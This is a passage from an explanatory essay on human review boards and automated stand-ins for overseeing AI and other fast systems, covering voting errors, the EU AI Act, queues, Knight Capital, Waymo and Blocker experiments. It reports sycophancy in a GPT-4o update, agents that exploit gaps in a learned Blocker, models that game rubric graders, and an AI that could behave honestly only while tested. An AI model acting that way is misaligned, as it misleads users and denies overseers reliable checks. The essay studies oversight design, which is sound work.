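One possible reason pairs did no better is social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which participants watched a computer screen for brief flashes. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as when they worked alone. The groups also thought of only 75 per cent as many uses for a common object. In some experiments, though, people performed better when others were present, particularly on familiar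 tasks.

Loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a vote. Suppose each member of the video board would miss 20 per cent of harmful sessions when working alone, but misses 40 per cent because six others are watching too. A majority then catches 71 per cent, fewer than the 80 per cent that one member working alone would catch. The board could at least detect the problem by planting test cases and scoring each member separately.

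Double checks in medicine depend on the same conditions. In the first stage of Utah's acne pilot, either of two physicians can stop a bad prescription. If each physician independently catches 80 per cent of bad prescriptions, the pair catches 96 per cent. But if the second physician simply agrees whenever a colleague has already approved a prescription, the figure stays at 80 per cent.

### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

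European law will require a double check for one type of AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be enabled to stay aware of it.

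Article 14 doesn't specify how many people should oversee most systems. The exception is remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

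The organisation therefore does nothing by default, and either of the two can veto action. If each wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent. But if each confirms 90 per cent of true matches, the organisation can act on only 81 per cent of them.

The two may not be very independent in practice. A passage in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. If they look at the same blurred image beside the same suggested match, they could wrongly confirm much more than 4 per cent.

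The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, and the London police's overconfidence in their matches shows how much a good second check might help.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, the start date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

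The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the standards only in October 2026. To work out what effective oversight means in practice, companies will have to rely largely on standards that have not yet been published.

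### When the verdict is only advice

Under the two-person rule, the organisation can't go ahead without the reviewers' confirmation, but at many companies reviewers can only advise. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the company released it anyway. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

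OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal drawn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

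Adding a useful signal can change which answer wins. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If feedback makes up 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.8 to 6.3. At 50 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7. The order changes at 40 per cent, although the scores from each signal stay the same.

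Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But OpenAI's launch process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

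OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective impressions alone. It launched the update because users who had tried the model had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

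Users are good judges of whether they enjoyed an answer, but they may well be wrong more often than right about whether a flattering answer is good for them. If so, collecting more of their votes only makes the wrong result more likely. The expert testers were a much smaller group, but they were answering a question closer to the right one.

Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting its automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgment. In hindsight that is hard to dispute, but a binding veto might not have stopped the update, because the testers had only a vague unease and might not have used it. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out well.

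A veto can block too many good updates if testers often object to them. Suppose testers object to 90 per cent of bad updates and 30 per cent of good ones, and one update in ten is bad. Of every 100 updates, they would block 9 bad ones and 27 good ones, and a company would soon look for ways around the veto. It might be better for an objection to delay the launch by a week while somebody investigates. At OpenAI, that would have given staff time to work out what felt off and build a test for it.

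After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. Until then, the safety evaluations that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers' concerns more weight, but the company still decides whether a concern is serious enough. A board with binding power would need a rule that the company couldn't waive when a launch was urgent.

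OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored the reaction over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Counted from the start of the release, the response delay was about three days for the partial remedy and five for the complete one.

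At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had kept a copy of the old model and could restore it, but that wouldn't undo what users had already done on the new model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions, a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

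## Whether people can act fast enough

OpenAI took about five days to replace its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some automated systems can do most of their damage in less than an hour, and a driverless car may need a decision within seconds. Whether a board can help in such cases depends on how quickly it responds and what the system does in the meantime.

### Where the time goes

The response delay has five parts: the time it takes to notice the failure, understand its cause, deliberate, vote, and put the decision into effect. At the video service, noticing took from Monday to Thursday, because nobody looked at the new pattern before the meeting. The members might then have spent an hour understanding the three-hour sessions, half an hour deliberating and five minutes voting, so faster voting would have made almost no difference. The engineers needed until Friday to write the new rule and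 switch it on.

The delay would have been longer if the pattern had started just after a Thursday meeting, because a whole review interval would have passed before the board saw it. The worst-case harm is *h* × (*T* + *d*), where *h* is the harm done per day, *T* is the review interval, and *d* is the time from the start of the review until the intervention takes effect.

If one session in 10,000 shows the pattern, the service has 4,000 bad sessions a day. If the board meets every seven days and the engineers need another day to act, the worst case is 32,000 bad sessions. Daily meetings would reduce that to 8,000. Hourly meetings would reduce it only to about 4,200, because the engineers would still need a day to act. To reduce it further, the board would need a faster way to act, such as a switch that suspends a pattern while the engineers write a permanent rule.

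The formula assumes that the board recognises the failure at the first review. If the board has an even chance of overlooking the failure at each review, the failure lasts one extra interval on average, with no upper limit on how long it could last. The formula also assumes that harm accumulates steadily. If the number of bad sessions doubled every day, eight days would produce about a million of them, half on the last day.

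### When decisions arrive faster than votes

A board that approves actions in advance may also have a queue. Suppose a group of agents asks for 600 decisions an hour, each decision takes a person two minutes, and the board has ten reviewers. Each reviewer clears 30 decisions an hour, so ten working separately clear 300, and the backlog grows by 300 an hour. If all ten must vote on each decision, they clear only 30 an hour, and the backlog grows by 570.

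| Reviewers per decision | Decisions cleared per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Time to clear that backlog if no more arrive | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2,400 | 8 hours | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 3,600 | 24 hours | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 4,560 | 152 hours | 200 |

A second opinion therefore halves the number of decisions the board can make, whether or not it improves them.

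Even a board that can keep up on average may be too slow, because requests don't arrive evenly. When every member votes on every case, the board handles one request at a time. In the standard model of such a queue, requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies widely around its average, here two minutes. The average wait is then 2*b*/(1 − *b*) minutes, where *b* is the share of the time the board is busy. This wait is two minutes when the board is busy half the time, 18 minutes at 90 per cent, and more than three hours at 99 per cent. A board that must answer quickly needs members who are often idle, which its owners may see as a waste of money.

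Reviewers also need rest. May Mobility, a driverless-vehicle company, told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote assistants take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. On that schedule, the ten reviewers working separately would make about 265 decisions an hour instead of 300.

### Taking over a car

Research on automated driving has often measured how fast one person can step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, measured from a warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

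A driver taking back control goes through most of the same stages as a board. The driver perceives the warning, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves hands and feet back to the controls, and acts. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the takeover on average. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over, so a board might also benefit from drills.

How much a warning helps is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a take-over request than without one. The *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associated such alerts with a much larger reduction in take-over time, of 64.7 per cent.

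These times partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed, so they do not show how fast people could respond if they had to. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The times were also measured only up to the driver's first action, so a quick response can still be wrong. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

A board could hardly react as fast as a driver, who is already in the car, can see the road and doesn't have to persuade anyone. If a system needs an answer within a few seconds, the board can only decide in advance which rule the system should follow.

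### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The software sent orders to stock exchanges and did not learn from rewards, but the case shows how people respond to a fast failure. The main record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the order's findings.

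A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal intended for the new code activated an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. The function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

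Staff could have noticed the problem before trading began, because an internal system sent them 97 emails naming the error, starting at 8:01 that morning. But the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy.

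Understanding the problem took longer, because the account held positions from several sources. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so the technology team looked for the cause while the system kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to fail like the eighth.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account's total position, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. No board could have reacted that quickly, but an automatic stop could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

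Stock exchanges use automatic stops, called circuit breakers, for the whole market. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. People choose the thresholds in advance, and a halt gives them time to think. A board could likewise decide in advance what should stop the agent, then decide after a stop whether to restart it.

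A circuit breaker has to measure something that changes when the system fails. Knight's position was easy to measure, but a proxy reward can keep rising during over-optimisation, so a breaker set to trip when the video service's score fell would not have tripped. A breaker that tripped on an unusual rise, such as the number of sessions above 200 points doubling within a day, might have caught the pattern on Monday. It would also have stopped the agent if a harmless new series had become popular enough to cause the same rise.

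### When output doubles

At one software company, output grew much faster than human review without an obvious fall in quality. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

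This is evidence that quality need not collapse once people can't keep up, but the company did not achieve this result by making its reviewers twice as fast.

| | Before the target or early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

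The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The researchers concluded that the company had kept pace by letting work skip human review. Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to final acceptance than comparable changes without the label.

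The reversal figures include only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so they leave out undiscovered security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Still, a surge in serious bugs would probably have shown up. The company could also test most changes and undo them later. The study therefore supports letting many reversible decisions through without human review, but it is weak evidence about irreversible ones.

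Other data suggest that human review is becoming less thorough elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. About 80 per cent of their pull requests without detectable AI use had a human review, about the same share as in early 2024, but reviewers wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of code.

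Automated help may not shorten the queue for people either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Afterwards, their maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more pull requests and 14 per cent more comments on each. Contributors had initially submitted more work in response to the tool. A board that clears its backlog with automation could attract new requests in the same way.

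### Military targeting

Military targeting can be fast, and its mistakes can be irreversible. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds or less. This average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because several teams may have worked at once or prepared some targets in advance.

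One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

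The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is unclear whether the AI contributed to the strike or whether reviewers with more time would have prevented it.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis ask for help when they are unsure what to do. A remote assistant looks at the situation and sends advice, which the car can reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad.

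When a Waymo car sends a request for advice to a human assistant, most of the delay comes from the assistant. Waymo said in a letter to Senator Markey that advice arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to review the request. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and resolves the vast majority of its requests before the assistant answers.

A fast answer can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a school bus and sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, the assistant replied "No". That answer led the car to leave a safe stop and illegally pass the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

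One assistant can serve 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. Outsiders can't easily judge how much spare capacity the assistants have. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and late answers added to the congestion.

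More than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

Such a backlog can form easily. If 1,500 cars each sent one request at the same moment, and each answer took 20 seconds, 70 assistants would need about seven minutes to reply to them all. In practice, some assistants would be busy with other cities, and cars that had received an answer would soon reach another dark traffic light and might ask again.

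Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits the queue explanation, since each car could follow its instructions correctly while the fleet overwhelmed the people supporting it. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. A board that works well for 100 agents may likewise fail with 3,000.

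### What the system does while the board is thinking

While a system waits for an answer, it can pause, continue, or fall back to a simpler rule. Which is best depends partly on how likely the proposed action is to be harmful. Suppose the video service's agent has found a new type of recommendation. Pausing costs the company $1,000 an hour. Continuing does $50,000 of harm an hour if the new type is bad. Falling back to an older recommender costs $300 an hour in lost revenue, plus $2,000 of harm an hour if the new type is bad, because the older recommender shows some of the same videos. The expected cost of each hour's wait is then as follows.

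| Chance that the new type is harmful | Pause | Continue | Use the older recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $50 | $302 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $500 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $25,000 | $1,300 |

Each default has the lowest average loss in one row, so the board could choose a different default for each type of action. But averages are a poor guide when the harm could be catastrophic, and a board might then prefer to pause even if the risk was very small.

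Pausing works well when little happens until the system restarts. A payment, for example, can usually wait an hour. Pausing is dangerous when events continue without the system, as they do around a car that stops in a traffic lane. It can also leave a job half done. If an agent stops while moving a hospital's patient records to a new database, doctors may be unable to use either the old database or the new one. Even at Knight, disconnecting the system sooner would not have undone the trades it had already made.

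The danger also grows when many systems pause together. Other drivers can usually get around one stalled taxi. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants handle each car's request separately. The power cut also both triggered the cars' requests for help and made stopped cars more dangerous. A company that tested its default on one car at a time would not have discovered this.

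Several car companies use a safer kind of pause. If a car can't reach an assistant in time, it tries to enter a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Senator Markey's office objected that this assumes the car can reach that condition without help. That assumption is weakest in a traffic jam, where there may be nowhere to pull over.

After the power cut, Waymo made its cars more likely to continue without asking a person first. It began giving them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests when the human assistants are busiest, but it also means that nobody checks some of those crossings. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants were preventing mistakes.

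Treating a dark traffic light as a four-way stop is one such simpler rule. It is slower than a green light, but every driver knows it and no one has to wait for an answer. For an agent with broader powers, the board would have to choose such a rule and test it before an emergency. It should also check that the rule doesn't depend on whatever has failed. The video service's older recommender would be little use as a fallback if it ran on the same broken servers as the new one.

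### Slowing down and batching

A board can also slow the agent down. If the video service let any new pattern reach only 1 per cent of its usual audience until the next review, the worst case would fall from 32,000 bad sessions to 320. But good patterns would also spread slowly, and if most new patterns are good, viewers would lose something nearly every week. Delays add up when each decision depends on the one before. An agent that waits two minutes for each of 100 consecutive approvals finishes three hours and 20 minutes later than one that needs none.

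Schulman expected pressure against any rule that slows things down, and competition adds to it. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, note that systems that don't wait for human decisions already have a limited speed advantage in high-frequency trading, where algorithms buy and sell far faster than people can. A speed limit would be easier to keep if it applied to every competitor than if one company imposed it on itself.

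Batching lets a board decide many similar cases at once. If the 600 hourly requests fell into 30 groups of 20, all ten reviewers could vote on each group in two minutes and just keep up. But each verdict would cover 20 actions, most of which nobody had looked at. If one action in every group were a harmful exception, and the reviewers judged each group by a typical example, they would approve 30 harmful actions an hour. Batching also makes the earliest requests wait for the rest. A type of request that arrives 20 times an hour takes about an hour to fill its group, so the board would need a separate queue for anything urgent.

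## Models that stand in for the board

Batching makes better use of the board's time, but the agent still has to wait for people. A model trained on the board's verdicts can review actions as fast as the agent proposes them, but the board must first give enough verdicts to train it.

### Learning from a person's blocks

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian.

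Their scheme has three stages.

1. A new agent plays a slowed-down game while a person watches every frame. If the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action and gives the agent a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The researchers train a classifier, the Blocker, on the record of what the person did and did not block.
3. The person leaves and the game returns to full speed. The Blocker checks every action for the next 12 to 24 hours of play, and in a real system it would never stop.

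The Blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. The researchers could start with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions too, and raise it until the agent was able to learn the game.

Nobody minds if an Atari agent dies a million times, so the researchers had to choose outcomes to count as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
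| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

The human work took four to four and a half hours per game. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each.

The researchers also tried penalising agents for catastrophes without blocking them. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped completely. In Pong, the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, so it had no further experience of it, and later training overwrote what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between about one in a billion and 30 per cent. A stand-in reviewer may therefore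 have to stay on permanently, however well the agent seems to behave.

A person could prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment. A Pong player can move the paddle up just before it enters the zone, but a player who loses a point may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues left out catastrophes that have to be prevented well in advance, which takes much more understanding. A board that supervises a business or a power grid would probably face many of them.

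### Why Road Runner went worse

In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird chased by a coyote. The agent can score more by letting the bird die at the right moment, because the bird then repeats part of the first level, where the agent earns more points than on the unfamiliar second level.

An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because that position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

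Part of the problem was careless labelling. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. But the agent could still raise its score by finding deaths that the Blocker would miss, so the Blocker had become part of the proxy that the agent was over-optimising.

The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, failed badly with new agents in three games. The Blocker may have done better because Pong's forbidden zone is always in the same place and easy to recognise.

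### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed to train a Blocker as

*C* = *t* × *R* × *N*

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *R* is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker must learn from. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *R* was 166 and *N* was 120, which comes to a little over four hours.

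*R* was small because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it learned to avoid the zone, *R* rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that already avoided the zone would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, the researchers estimated that the watching would take a year or more.

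A board has the same difficulty with rare failures. Suppose one in 10,000 of the video service's sessions shows a harmful pattern, and a member needs five minutes to judge a session. Finding 120 examples in a random sample would take 100,000 hours, or about seven years for seven people working full time.

The researchers suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes, perhaps in a simulation, to collect examples faster. They also suggested calling the person back only in unfamiliar situations, but the program that decides when to call must catch every new type of catastrophe. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that a complete handover may be impossible in many domains, because the agent may not try some actions or meet some situations until late in training.

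### A reviewer that is only roughly right

Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. They added a speed limit for the paddle, with a large penalty for breaking it. In one condition a program blocked every action that would break the limit, and in the other the agent only received the penalty. They ran 16 trials.

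After 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent had learned to avoid high speeds and played almost as well as the blocked one. But its total score over the period was around five times worse, because it had learned by breaking the limit. Blocking did not seem to slow learning. The program could read the paddle's exact speed, so the experiment shows the benefit of a nearly perfect reviewer, but not whether a model could learn to review that well from people's verdicts.

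Abel and colleagues also worked out what a less accurate reviewer can guarantee if it estimates the value of every action to within *β* points. If it blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2*β* below the highest, it never blocks the best action and never allows one that is more than 4*β* worse than the best.

For example, if *β* is 5 and the best action is worth 50, the reviewer at worst estimates the best action at 45 and another at 55. The gap is 10, so the best action survives. The reviewer might also estimate a bad action worth 30 at 35, and that action survives if the highest estimate is 45. No action worth less than 30 can survive.

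The guarantee requires the error to be small for every action, which is a much stronger condition than a small average error. The Blocker in Road Runner could have been accurate in nearly every position and still failed, because the agent went to the corner where the Blocker was wrong.

### Acting on a predicted verdict

A Blocker can only veto what the agent proposes, but Paul Christiano suggested letting predicted verdicts choose the actions as well. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he described an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer does not have to rate most actions. Even when the agent makes a decision in a fraction of a second, it can predict what the overseer would say about it after hours of thought, with assistants and powerful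 computers.

Christiano expected this design to fail more gently than an agent with a fixed goal. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent should behave carelessly too, and people would soon notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake. However, an agent that relies on the overseer's ratings can't use ideas whose merit the overseer would not recognise. In chess, for example, it plays the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

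The overseer also has to choose ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever choice turns out better and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano proposes penalising excess caution only slightly. If waiting is rated 0.995 when the bridge would have held and 1 when it would have collapsed, its expected rating is just over 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so the agent waits.

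In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano described how such an agent could keep consulting people. Each time it needs a verdict, it sends the case to a person with a small probability, say 0.001 per cent. Either way, it acts at once on its prediction of what the person would say if asked.

If the video service sampled 0.001 per cent of its sessions, it would send its board 2,800 a week. To send 50, it would have to pick at random about one session in 5.6 million. The members could spend all week on each one because the agent would not be waiting for them. Christiano thought the slow pace would even allow a whole democracy to act as the overseer.

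However, a verdict that arrives after the agent has acted can improve only later predictions. If the agent wrongly predicts that the board would approve an irreversible act, it will go ahead even when the case has been randomly selected for board review.

Christiano argued against reducing the probability of consulting people to zero, because the predictor needs data and people who are never consulted forget how to do the job. He also proposed a test of whether the predictor is good enough. Developers would record the circumstances of past decisions and have people reach a verdict on each after long consideration. They would then compare how well the predictor and a human operator working at normal speed predict those verdicts. If the predictor does better, the case for having the operator decide is much weaker.

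### Whether the real board is still needed

Some people conclude that accurately predicting a committee's verdict makes the committee unnecessary. A committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, so an AI good at predicting such systems could work out the verdict without a meeting. This would save time, and the agent would have no real meeting to influence.

Somebody still has to check whether the model's predictions are accurate. People's values also change, so a model that was right last year may be wrong now. An AI that recognises when people are testing it could predict honestly during the test and behave differently afterwards.

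Both sides accept that a good predictor reduces the number of verdicts people must give. They disagree about whether people can ever stop checking, and the arithmetic supports continuing. If the video board compares 3,000 random predictions with its own verdicts and finds no disagreement, it can be 95 per cent confident that the predictor errs in fewer than one case in 1,000. That still allows up to 280,000 errors a week. At 50 comparisons a week, the test takes more than a year, and it provides almost no information about a catastrophe too rare to appear in the sample.

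Christiano suggested that when stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes require the agent to ask the real person even if the agent has correctly predicted the answer. The agent would then also ask in some cases where it wrongly believes it knows the answer. This focuses the checks on the cases that matter most, as long as the agent recognises that the stakes are high.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raised a more basic objection, which Christiano summarised in a comment on Arbital. A model that predicts people's verdicts might learn a general rule, such as that people approve whatever maximises some measure of "utility". The rule could fit every verdict so far and still be wrong in a new situation, where following it might kill the users. Collecting more ordinary verdicts would not necessarily reveal the mistake.

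### When an agent trains against an AI grader

The most common stand-ins today are AI graders. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias towards features such as length or flattery, and random noise. Training can raise the score by raising either quality or bias. If a correction adds one point of quality and padding adds two points of bias, training favours the padding.

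Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using an AI grader that checked each answer against a list of written criteria. They then had three stronger models from different companies check the answers against the same criteria.

Before training, a weak grader wrongly gave credit in 10.3 per cent of its medical judgements, and a strong one in 4.8 per cent. At regular points during training, three stronger models judged the criteria for which the model being trained had newly earned credit. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent across the two subjects.

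The initial error rates are shares of all judgements, while the later figures cover only new credits, so the two sets are not directly comparable. But the rise from 39 to 65 per cent shows that a grader can become less reliable as a model trains against it. A board that tested a stand-in only on ordinary cases would miss this decline.

Many of the errors were simple. A grader accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement, assumed a point the answer never made, or gave credit merely for being on the right topic. Both graders made these types of error in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

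Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require an outside judge. They measured how much less likely the model was to write its answers when it could not see the criteria. In all four main runs, this gap was narrowest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it did not show when to stop.

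A more accurate grader can't fix a bad list of criteria. The three stronger models compared answers in medicine from a model trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The criteria gave about 90 per cent of their weight to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to checking facts or avoiding faults. The judges were all AI models, so they may share some biases, but the same judges reversed their preference when they stopped using the criteria.

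As a partial remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion always counting. Leaving out 30 to 50 per cent worked best. This makes a flawed list harder to exploit, but it can't supply missing criteria.

### AI that helps people review

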